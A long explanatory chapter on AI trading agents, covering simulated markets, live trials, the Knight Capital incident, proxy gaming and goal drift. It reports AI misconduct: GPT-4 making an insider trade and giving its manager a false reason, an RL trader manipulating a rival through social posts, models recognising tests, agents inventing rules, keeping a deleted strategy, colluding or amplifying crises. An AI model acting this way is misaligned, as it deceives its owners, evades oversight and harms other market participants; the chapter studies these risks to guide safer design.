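A simulation can also affect the world through its results. Suppose a trading firm's software automatically installs whichever strategy earned the most in last night's simulated runs. The simulation then determines the next day's real trades, even though the agents in it never touch a real account. A person should decide whether to use the result, based on whether it is likely to hold outside the simulation.

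### How language-model traders differ from people

A completely isolated simulated market can still mislead if its traders don't behave like real ones. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in an experiment where human traders are known to produce price bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest, and traders can buy and sell shares. At the end, each share converts into 14 units of cash.

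The share's fundamental value, meaning what it is worth for the income it brings, is also 14. The share pays 0.7 a period on average, which equals the interest on 14 units of cash. Anyone who pays 30 for a share is relying on someone else to pay a similar price later.

Henning and colleagues tested six models, filling each market with 20 copies of a single model. They also ran 19 markets with human traders, some of them students and staff at Caltech and others recruited online. The distances below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

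| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Formed a small bubble, then crashed |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Formed a bubble, then crashed |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Kept rising without a crash |
| People (average of the markets) | 20.7 | Formed a large bubble |

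Even the least accurate model kept the price about four times closer to 14 than people did. When all six models traded together, with four copies of each, the price stayed near 14 in two runs. A bubble formed in the third, but its peak was lower than the human average. Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such agents to replace human participants, or even to pilot an experiment meant for people.

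People had 20 seconds to enter their orders and did a short gambling task between rounds, while the models had no time limit and no such task. Time pressure may explain part of the gap. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and later experiments give more mixed results.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different market, where six agents forecast the price for 50 periods and the price depends largely on their average forecast. The fundamental value is 60. A bubble here means that the price stays above 300 for at least three periods, which happened in five of six markets with human forecasters. Five of the models formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Three newer models kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. One model, Qwen3-14B, formed bubbles only when its step-by-step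 reasoning was switched on.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. About half the runs produced a bubble. In 12% of them, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the trouble came later, so a researcher who stopped halfway would have missed it.

An agent's behavior also depends on which other agents are in the market. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash priced the asset correctly when trading with copies of themselves, but each followed price trends when it traded with five Qwen3-14B agents. Following the trend was sensible, since a forecast of 60 earns nothing while everyone else drives the price towards 1,000. A test among identical copies is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will act in a mixed market.

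Some language-model traders resemble human traders. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that their agents expected recent price movements to continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Changing the prompt made bubbles larger or smaller. Researchers may therefore be able to make agents look human by adjusting the prompt, which is a reason to check the agents against human data not used in the adjustment.

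Language models trading with each other can also settle on a price less reliably than people do. Struski and colleagues used their order book to repeat a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Six trades a round at about $2.00 would capture all the available gains, although no trader knows this. Among Smith's human traders, the typical deviation from $2.00 shrank from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth. With GPT-5.4 it shrank only from 20.1% to 15.6%, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew from 24.7% to 28.1%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest final deviation of the three models, at 11.7%.

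GPT-5.4 agents completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round on average. They kept improving their offers by one cent, and the round ended before they agreed on a price. The 300-turn limit contributed to this, and longer rounds might have produced more trades.

Language models were much calmer than people in one classic experiment and worse at finding the right price in another, so assuming that they are simply calmer does not correct for these differences. Struski and colleagues recommend checking simulated people against human results wherever such results exist. Where none exist, researchers can use the simulation to form hypotheses about what people might do, but they still have to test those hypotheses on people.

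The grocer could run into the same problem with simulated customers. If they buy sensible amounts before a snowstorm, her agent may pass every test and still leave the shelves empty when real customers stockpile bread.

Language models are more suitable when they represent other language models, as in Project Logos. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) suggests that they may also help test market rules when researchers want to know how rational traders would behave. But researchers should first check that the agents are rational in that market, since GPT-5.4 passed up profitable trades in one of the simplest markets.

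### When a model recognises the test

An agent may behave differently in a simulation because it recognises the experiment. Saxena and colleagues gave each model the experiment's instructions and asked it to identify the study and predict the result. Four of the 15 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the study and its main finding. A fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified only the finding, and no model correctly stated how high the bubbles had risen.

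At least one model used this knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which nobody had given it. It used what it knew to predict the other agents' forecasts, and earned more than they did. A live market has no such published formula, so the same agent might do worse there.

Saxena and colleagues argue that their main results are not explained by models recognising the experiment, because no model reproduced the human outcome exactly. This is only partly reassuring, because all three models that priced the asset correctly showed some sign of recognising the experiment, so prior knowledge may have helped them. Prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since the model o3 also recognised the study and formed a bubble every time.

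A more serious possibility is that a model behaves well because it can tell someone is testing it. Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and act differently when someone is watching. Her remark shows that a senior regulator takes the problem seriously, but it is not a measurement. If a model complies selectively, as Adewumi and colleagues warn, running it longer in the same simulation will not reveal this.

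### Deciding whether to rely on a simulated result

JPMorgan has tested agents that divide a portfolio among investments, using a backtest, which replays past prices and calculates what a strategy would have earned. The best agents beat both a standard mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model, with smaller swings in value, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*.

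The test put no money at risk, but it is weak evidence for giving an agent a real portfolio. The models may have learned in training how those years turned out. An agent's orders can't change historical prices, and the best of several agents probably owes some of its lead to luck. The choice of years also matters. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, points out that portfolios built by language models do well in stable markets and worse in volatile ones.

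Anyone relying on a simulated result should be able to answer yes to all the questions below. If the simulation is not sealed, it should stop until someone seals it. A "no" to any other question means the agent still needs supervision when it first acts on real systems.

- Is the simulation cut off from real accounts, people and computers, and has somebody checked those systems for signs of a leak?
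- Do the simulated people or traders behave like real ones in a comparable situation?
- Were there enough runs, and were they long enough, to show how often things go badly?
- Does the result hold with different prompts, and with different agents for company?
- Did the runs include the rare conditions that would cost the most?
- Does the agent behave the same way when the names, numbers and story change, so that it is less likely to recognise the test?

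## Letting a trading bot run by itself

A trading bot is a program that decides what to buy and sell and sends the orders to a market. Nobody can take back a trade once the other side has accepted it, so the bot lacks a simulation's main safeguard, the ability to start again. Firms have nevertheless let trading bots run unattended for decades.

### The steps from price to trade

Suppose the grocer gives a bot $10,000 to trade one company's shares, which cost $50 each. The bot goes through seven steps each round.

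| Step | What the bot does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads the latest price, $50 | The price is out of date |
| Signal | Finds that the average price over 10 days is above the average over 50, which its rule treats as a reason to buy | The rule worked in the past by luck |
| Position size | Chooses 50 shares, so that selling after a $2 fall would cost $100, or 1% of the account | The price drops by $5 overnight, before the bot can sell |
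| Risk check | Confirms that the order, about $2,500, is under a $3,000 cap | The check covers each order but not the total |
| Order | Offers to buy 50 shares at up to $50.10 | The bot sends the order twice |
| Fill | Gets 30 shares at $50.10, because nobody will sell the other 20 at that price | The price moves away while the order waits |
| Update | Records 30 shares and $8,497 in cash | The bot fails to record the 30 shares and buys them again |

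Tests of trading agents often neglect what happens after the agent decides to trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, found that trading costs were reported for only 47 of 80 tested systems, and that the way orders became trades was explained for only 47. Costs can easily decide the result. A bot that invests its whole account and sells everything again each day, paying 0.1% on each trade, loses about 40% of its money to costs in a year.

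Mistakes in the update step can be just as expensive, because the bot bases its next order on its record of what it owns. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an experiment called TradeTrap in which tampering with an agent's stored records led to a 61% loss without setting off the usual safeguards. They found no study that checked an agent's records against its broker's after someone deliberately introduced errors.

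### What a bot can do that its owner did not write down

The grocer's bot follows fixed rules. It can't read a news story or revise its rule about the 10-day average, and a programmer could in principle work out its response to any price. But a large trading system contains old code and combinations of settings that nobody has thought about for years, so even a fixed-rule bot can do something its owner never intended.

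With reinforcement learning, the owner sets a reward instead of writing trading rules. The program trades on past or simulated prices, receives a score such as the change in the account's value, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. It may find a tactic that the owner would have forbidden. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The trader learned to manipulate another trader that reacted to market sentiment through these posts, raising its own profit by about 50%.

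A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can respond to events those instructions don't list, such as a court ruling or a chief executive's resignation. It can also misread the instructions or add to them. DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading agents, found many such errors before it let agents trade with customers' money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of tests, agents cited nonexistent rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their decisions to sell. Rewording the prompt cut this to 3%. When the group moved a sentence about fees from the prompt's eighth paragraph to its first, agents mentioned fees in 74% of their decisions, up from 3%.

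Old instructions can also remain in an agent's memory after its owner deletes them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in the laboratory's later system that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted. The agent was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

An agent may even break the law and conceal it. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio under pressure and received inside information about a company. It made the illegal trade more often than not, and then usually gave its manager a false reason. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate to nearly zero. GPT-4 is an old model, so the experiment doesn't show how often current models would do the same, but it is evidence that an owner cannot rely on an agent's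 own explanation of a trade.

### Why firms automated trading early

Speed was one reason to let trading bots run by themselves. High-frequency traders act in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Trading also produces a daily profit or loss, so an owner can easily tell whether the bot did well. And a broker's software can enforce limits by rejecting orders that are too large.

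Speed is a much weaker reason to skip human approval when the bot runs on language models. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several models act as a firm's analysts, traders and risk managers. Even its fastest configuration typically took more than four minutes to reach a decision, and a person could read the proposed order in a fraction of that time. The better reason is that few owners want to approve orders day and night. DX Research Group's agents, for example, made 12 to 15 decisions an hour for three weeks.

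A bot's daily profit is less informative than it looks because it depends heavily on luck. Suppose a bot has a real advantage that earns 0.05% a day on average, or about 13% a year, and its daily results typically vary by 1%. After *n* days, the uncertainty in its average result is about 1% divided by the square root of *n*. The advantage reaches twice that uncertainty only after (2 × 1 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,600 trading days, or more than six years. An owner who judges the bot after a good month is mostly judging its luck. Profit can also be the wrong thing to reward, even when the owner measures it perfectly.

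Borrowing can make the loss larger than the stake. If the grocer uses her $10,000 to take a position worth $50,000, a 20% fall in the price wipes out her money. A sudden 25% fall costs her $12,500, so she owes $2,500 unless the broker closes the position in time.

Agents in DX Research Group's later system typically borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones, when a sensible trader would have borrowed less. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving beforehand. In every group the typical position was five times the money behind it, even though prices in the most volatile group moved almost six times as much as in the calmest. Forced closures, which happen when losses have used up most of the money behind a position, ended 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. Most of these accounts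 were simulated, and a real exchange would have closed losing positions sooner.

Finally, a bot's trades change the prices other people pay. Automated selling can lower prices and trigger more automated selling, as in the flash crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Even a single firm's error can move the share prices of dozens of companies.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

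Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a malfunction one morning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the malfunction.

The system that failed was a router, which took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had traded the right number of shares. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. If Power Peg ran after that change, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

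In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, the yes-or-no setting on an order that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, where the flag still started Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

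Between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on the warning.

When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders and didn't stop. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, or roughly 1,500 a second.

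Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

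By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The share prices of 37 companies moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors who traded that morning got better or worse prices. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

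The router was running Knight's own code on a server that Knight had forgotten to update. It had learned nothing and had no goal of its own, so making a trading agent's model more intelligent or better aligned would not protect its owner from this kind of loss. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been a better safeguard, and a second check of the eight servers could have prevented the incident.

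Knight had also missed an earlier chance to look for such gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Language-model agents depend on ordinary software in the same way. DX Research Group's agents could attach an automatic exit to a new position, which would close it if the price moved too far. Over one 48-hour period, the agents made their decisions correctly, but a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without an automatic exit.

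### What firms allow in 2026

Individual investors can already hand trading over to an agent. Robinhood, an American brokerage app, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That count doesn't show how much money the accounts hold or how often their owners approve trades. Ang (2026) reports in *Who's trading your crypto?* that Alex Svanevik, who runs the data firm Nansen, expects trading through agents to be the norm in cryptocurrency by 2028. Svanevik has a stake in that forecast because his firm sells data to traders.

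Professional firms use agents too, but often for tasks that support trading rather than trading itself. Graham (2026) reports in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* that agent features have become common in the workflow tools of capital markets, but doubts whether the trend will last. A bank that uses one of these tools may not have given it permission to trade. Banks' announcements are also hard to compare, because there is no agreed definition of an agent and no good way to measure the return on investment. Alexander and Xiao (2026) give this as a reason to be sceptical in *An agentic bank?*

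In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said they expected to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry about rogue agents is reasonable. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either kill switches or procedures for reporting failures in their AI models. A fund manager also has to explain losses to clients, which someone with a Robinhood account may not have to do.

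### Results of live trials

Several groups have let language models trade in live markets and published the results. The company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the rules. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* announced a currency-trading trial at the University of Hong Kong. Ren and colleagues summarise a test called DeepFund, and Barton and colleagues report on DX Research Group's two systems, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP.

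| Trial | Length | Traders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season (2025) | Just over two weeks | Six models with $10,000 of real money each | Two gained; returns from +22% to −59% |
| DeepFund | 24 trading days | Nine models | One made money, while the S&P 500 share index fell 6.9% |
| HKU's Agentic Trader (2026) | Six weeks | Ten models with $100,000 each | Returns from +9.9% to −15.1% |
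| DX Terminal Pro (2026) | 21 days | 3,505 agents using one model and real cryptocurrency | 16.2% made a profit |
| DXAP (2026) | 69 days | 500–599 agents, mostly with simulated money | 15% of active accounts were up in the final week, against 53% of a sample of human traders |

The contests between models are weak evidence of which model trades best, because each model has one account and trades for only a few weeks, so a single lucky bet can decide the ranking. HKU Business School named Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage of its announcement and Kimi in another, and did not say whether the money was real. Protos puts GPT-5's loss in Alpha Arena at 63%, while the balance in ForkLog's report implies 59%. Either loss is severe, but it covers only two weeks of trading.

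DX Terminal Pro is better evidence because thousands of agents took part. Their owners could adjust settings, write a strategy and pause trading, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. The typical account ended with about half its starting value, but owners as a group withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so some accounts must have done far better. Trading conditions were unusually harsh. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, so buying and then selling a coin cost about 4.5%. The organisers also periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

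The agents in DXAP would have lost about $148,000 over seven weeks even without trading fees. They won 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the human sample. That sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders and so make the agents look somewhat worse by comparison. But in the simulated accounts, every order went through at the current price, which made the agents' results look better. The finding that neither group of agents had an advantage in predicting prices is fairly convincing for these markets, because the laboratory had little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures.

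Owners' settings mattered a great deal in DXAP. Agents told to follow rising prices and trade as often as possible held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the forced closures. Agents with the same strategy that were set to trade less often had none in 411 positions. Barton and colleagues calculated that having software close each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, which was not enough to make the agents profitable.

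Newer models have done better in at least one test. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) gave agents disguised market data, which makes it harder for a model to use what it remembers about past prices. It reports average returns of 20.9% and 19.6% in two experiments for agents using Claude Opus 5.5, with eight agents in each. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol returned 2.5% and 1.9%, and in the second experiment six of the eight never risked any money. The Opus 5.5 results are encouraging, but agents trading in the same market are affected by the same rises and falls, so eight similar results are much weaker evidence than eight results from different periods.

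Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from DXAP with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although one model cost 25 times as much to run as another. The two findings may both be right, since predicting cryptocurrency prices a few hours ahead could be too hard for any of the models. An owner should test an agent in the market where it will trade, and for much longer than a contest lasts.

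Backtests are a poor guide to how a trading agent will perform. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% when the agents were tested on periods after their models' training data ended. Another study extended earlier tests from a few months and a handful of companies to 20 years and more than 100 companies, and most of the reported advantage disappeared.

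### What published designs leave out

Someone building a trading agent is likely to start from a published design. Wang and Saxena selected 15 designs from 127 candidate papers and examined how each would cope with a market shock or an attack. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. For TradingAgents, which more than 100,000 people have bookmarked on the code-sharing site GitHub, that wait could last four minutes. None of the designs both recorded where a piece of news came from and required a second source before acting on it.

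Wang and Saxena tested how three current models react to unconfirmed news. Each model held 300 shares and, in half the cases, saw an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. One model sold in 77% of those cases and the other two in all of them, usually selling every share. The models were sometimes more careful with famous hoaxes, perhaps because they remembered them. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of cases after reading a false 2013 report that an attack had injured Barack Obama. When they replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

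Seven of the 15 designs had published code, and none of that code enforced a maximum position or loss independently of the language model. QuantAgent's paper described a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but its code included neither. Two other designs ran model-written programs directly on the user's computer without isolating them from the rest of the system.

These findings concern research designs. A company may add the missing controls before it deploys an agent, and a paper may omit a control that exists. None of the published code could place an order with a broker, so anyone who wants to trade with it has to write that part. A hobbyist who adds only a connection to a brokerage account will have an agent that can spend money with no firm limit on its losses.

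Writing the limits into the prompt is a poor alternative, as the Replit case showed. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to get an agent to carry out 36 unauthorised financial actions. The agent accepted all 36 when it had no rules and 20 when the rules were in its prompt. When separate software checked the agent's authority before each action, none of the 36 went through, and all eight legitimate requests did.

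## Setting the goal, and how an agent comes to pursue something else

Separate software can block orders that a trading agent has no authority to place, but it can't check whether the orders it allows serve the owner's purpose. An agent authorized to buy milk can still buy the wrong amount every day for a year. It may be bad at the job, or it may be competently pursuing a slightly different goal from the owner's, which is goal misalignment. In the second case, a more capable model may do more harm.

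### Four routes to the wrong goal

The goal may leave out something the owner wants. Suppose the grocer tells her agent to keep spoilage as low as possible. The surest way to do that is to order too little. The shelves are then empty by four in the afternoon, but Friday's summary shows the lowest spoilage in the shop's history. With nobody watching the agent, she will discover the problem only by measuring something she didn't ask it to improve, such as how often a shelf stood empty.

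Training can also instil a goal that nobody wrote down. Because it is hard to write a formula for good behaviour, developers often show people two answers and ask which is better. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech on AI and financial stability, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee pointed out that the resulting reward function, the rule that scores the model's behaviour, is unknown. If people tended to prefer agreeable answers, the model may have learned to please whoever writes to it. If the grocer's agent has this habit, it will accept a salesman's surplus yoghurt however carefully she words her instructions. She has a fair chance of finding the habit in tests, because it is present from the first day and appears in different kinds of jobs.

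Drift appears later, as an agent that runs for weeks accumulates a long record of its own orders and messages, and the original instructions become a small part of what it reads before each decision. It may start to continue the pattern of its recent orders instead of following the instructions. An owner who checks carefully only in the first week will miss this. To test for drift, the owner can give a fresh copy of the agent the same instructions and the same evening's stock figures, without the history, and see whether it places the same order.

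An agent can also take an instruction as permission to do more than the owner meant. An agent told never to run out of bread might sign a year's contract with a second bakery. Its log could look normal for months before that contract, which would be the first action of its kind. The owner would notice it sooner in a list of new kinds of action than in a list of the largest payments.

Any of these could leave a cold room full of yoghurt, but the remedies differ. Retraining the model won't fix a goal that doesn't account for empty shelves, and a habit learned in training will mostly persist after the goal is rewritten.

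### The arithmetic of choosing by a proxy

Hall warns that a system targets whatever measure its reward function specifies, so a proxy that works at first may stop working later. Some simple mathematics shows how. Suppose a firm scores many trading strategies on past prices. Each score *P* is the sum of the strategy's true value *U* and an error *E*, which covers luck and anything the score leaves out:

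P = U + E

Suppose *U* and *E* are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and the same variance, and one strategy scores 4. Because *U* and *E* have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the expected value of *U* is 2. More generally, the expected value of *U* is the score multiplied by the variance of *U* and divided by the sum of the variances of *U* and *E*. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value for a score of 4 would be only 1.

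The firm will be disappointed, but choosing the highest score is still its best policy, because a higher score always means a higher expected value. This isn't true when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose *U* and most errors have a variance of 1, but one error in 1,000 comes from a bell curve ten times as wide, perhaps because of faulty price data.

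| Score | Expected true value if all errors are normal | Expected true value if one error in 1,000 comes from the wider curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

If the errors are normally distributed, a strategy that scores 8 most likely has a true value of 4 and an error of 4. A score of 8 is much more likely to come from one very large error when the errors have heavy tails, so the firm learns almost nothing about the strategy from that score and would do better to choose one that scored 4.

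This matters more as the firm tests more strategies. Someone comparing ten strategies would almost never see a score above 8. A program that tries 100,000 would find about 20 such scores, nearly all of them flukes, and would choose the highest.

This calculation assumes the agent only picks from a fixed list. An agent that acts in the world can also increase the error directly. The grocer's agent could record sour milk as "given to staff", which improves the spoilage figure without helping the shop. The true value can then fall as the score rises, even without heavy tails.

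### A profit record with the loss missing

Profit over a trial period is a proxy with exactly this kind of error. Imagine a bot that gains $1,000 on 99.5% of days and loses $300,000 on the rest. Its average result is:

0.995 × $1,000 − 0.005 × $300,000 = −$505 a day

The chance of 100 days in a row without a loss is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. An owner who tries the bot for 100 days will therefore probably see a profit of $100,000 and no losing days. A sound bot that averages $300 a day, with ordinary ups and downs, would look much worse. A firm that tried ten of the bad bots would expect about six to finish the 100 days without a loss, and would probably promote one of those.

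A bot can learn to behave like this without being designed to. Selling insurance against a market crash follows the same pattern, earning small, steady premiums until a crash causes a large loss. A program that learns from a few calm years, with daily profit as its reward, may well settle on such trades because they had no large losses in that period.

A longer trial is of limited help. The bot has a 29% chance of getting through a year (about 250 trading days) without a loss. Even if the owner knew that any loss would be $300,000, she would need about 900 loss-free days, more than three years, to be 95% confident that the bot at least breaks even. She would learn more in an afternoon by looking at what the bot holds and working out how much it would lose if prices fell by a fifth overnight.

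People make the same mistake. When Hall started trading in the mid-1990s, a senior trader told him, half joking, that the more you do, the more you make. The hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates, was doing well at the time. It almost collapsed in 1998, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. LTCM's risk calculations had left out data from earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987.

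### An agent that profits from a crisis

Hall imagines an agent called Flo that trades by predicting what other traders will do. Flo trains in a market alongside other agents and keeps whatever behaviour earns the most. It can make large profits from big price swings if it predicts them, and some of its own trades make those swings bigger. For example, it might sell into a falling market when it expects that others will soon have to sell too. If such trades are profitable, training reinforces them, and Flo acquires an incentive to amplify any shock. On a normal day there is no shock to amplify, so Flo's owner could watch it for months and see nothing unusual.

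For this to happen, Flo must be large enough to move prices, its reward must be almost entirely profit, and the market it trains in must respond to its trades. The last condition matters because an agent that trains on a replay of historical prices can't learn to move them. It could learn this in a simulation where other traders react, or by continuing to learn in the live market. Hall's recommendation to test agents in simulated markets with many agents is sensible, but a firm that also trained its agents there for profit alone could produce the behaviour it was testing for.

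The supporting evidence comes from simulations. Hall cites one by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs that were not told to collude earned, in some conditions, almost as much as a full cartel would. Prices became less informative, and trading without moving them became harder. The simulated trader that learned to manipulate a rival through social media posts is a small example of the same thing.

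Hall presented all this as a future risk. In October 2025 he told members of the British parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. But the argument has gained support inside the Bank. *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* describes a report in which the whole Financial Policy Committee warned that models might learn that extreme volatility benefits the firms they serve. Hall returned to agents in November 2026 with "Principals and Agents", published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The human traders who spoke to St. Clair that month thought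 agentic traders were still a long way off, which would give regulators time to run the simulations first if the traders are right.

Whether Flo is aligned also depends on whose wishes count. Its owner might be delighted with the profits from a crash, and Flo would then be aligned with its owner but misaligned with everybody else. Human traders are also tempted to profit at others' expense, and Britain's financial regulator deals with this through rules against market abuse. Hall suggests training agents on the rule book and then checking that they value compliance itself, not just avoiding getting caught.

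### A shop that was too kind to its customers

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let one of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent was supposed to make a profit but lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind.

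Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. That would explain the discounts, which all erred in the customer's favour. It doesn't explain the $100 offer, where the same action would have pleased the customer and made money, but the agent didn't take it. Some of the losses were therefore due to incompetence. The customers were also colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so a shop with ordinary customers might have done better.

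A second phase later that year used newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The owner of a real shop can copy these procedures without retraining the model.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put several models in charge of a simulated vending machine, with five runs for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, turning $500 into about $2,200, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with $476. Some runs collapsed after the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then went off on a tangent and rarely recovered. These models are old, and the averages are out of date. The gap between a model's best and worst runs is more useful, because an owner who leaves an agent alone gets the result of one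 run rather than the average.

### Drift over long runs

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between long-running agents' failures and the moment their memory filled up. Experiments that put agents under pressure suggest another cause.

Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as maximising profit, and received news and messages that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as reducing emissions. All the agents drifted from their original goal to some extent, and they drifted further when they had first spent a long time on a temporary goal meant to serve the main one. Reminding the agent in the prompt that it had only one goal reduced the drift substantially.

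*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, using runs of 30 steps and ten random starting points. It scored drift from 0 (all the money is in companies that serve the goal) to 1 (all of it is in companies that don't). GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

Then the researchers let the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its history still in view. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. This resembles what happens when a firm upgrades its agent's model and keeps the old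 records, which many firms would do without a second thought. (Agents can also pick up cheating from one another while they work together, but here the written history was enough.)

An agent's history can outweigh even a rewritten instruction. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues edited the original prompt after 15 steps to change the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, much like the trading agent that kept using a strategy its owner had deleted. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

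A quick test of whether a model obeys its system prompt does not identify the models that will drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model a goal in its system prompt and a contradictory goal in the next message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had drifted in several experiments. The Gemini models did very badly on this test but resisted drift better than Qwen did.

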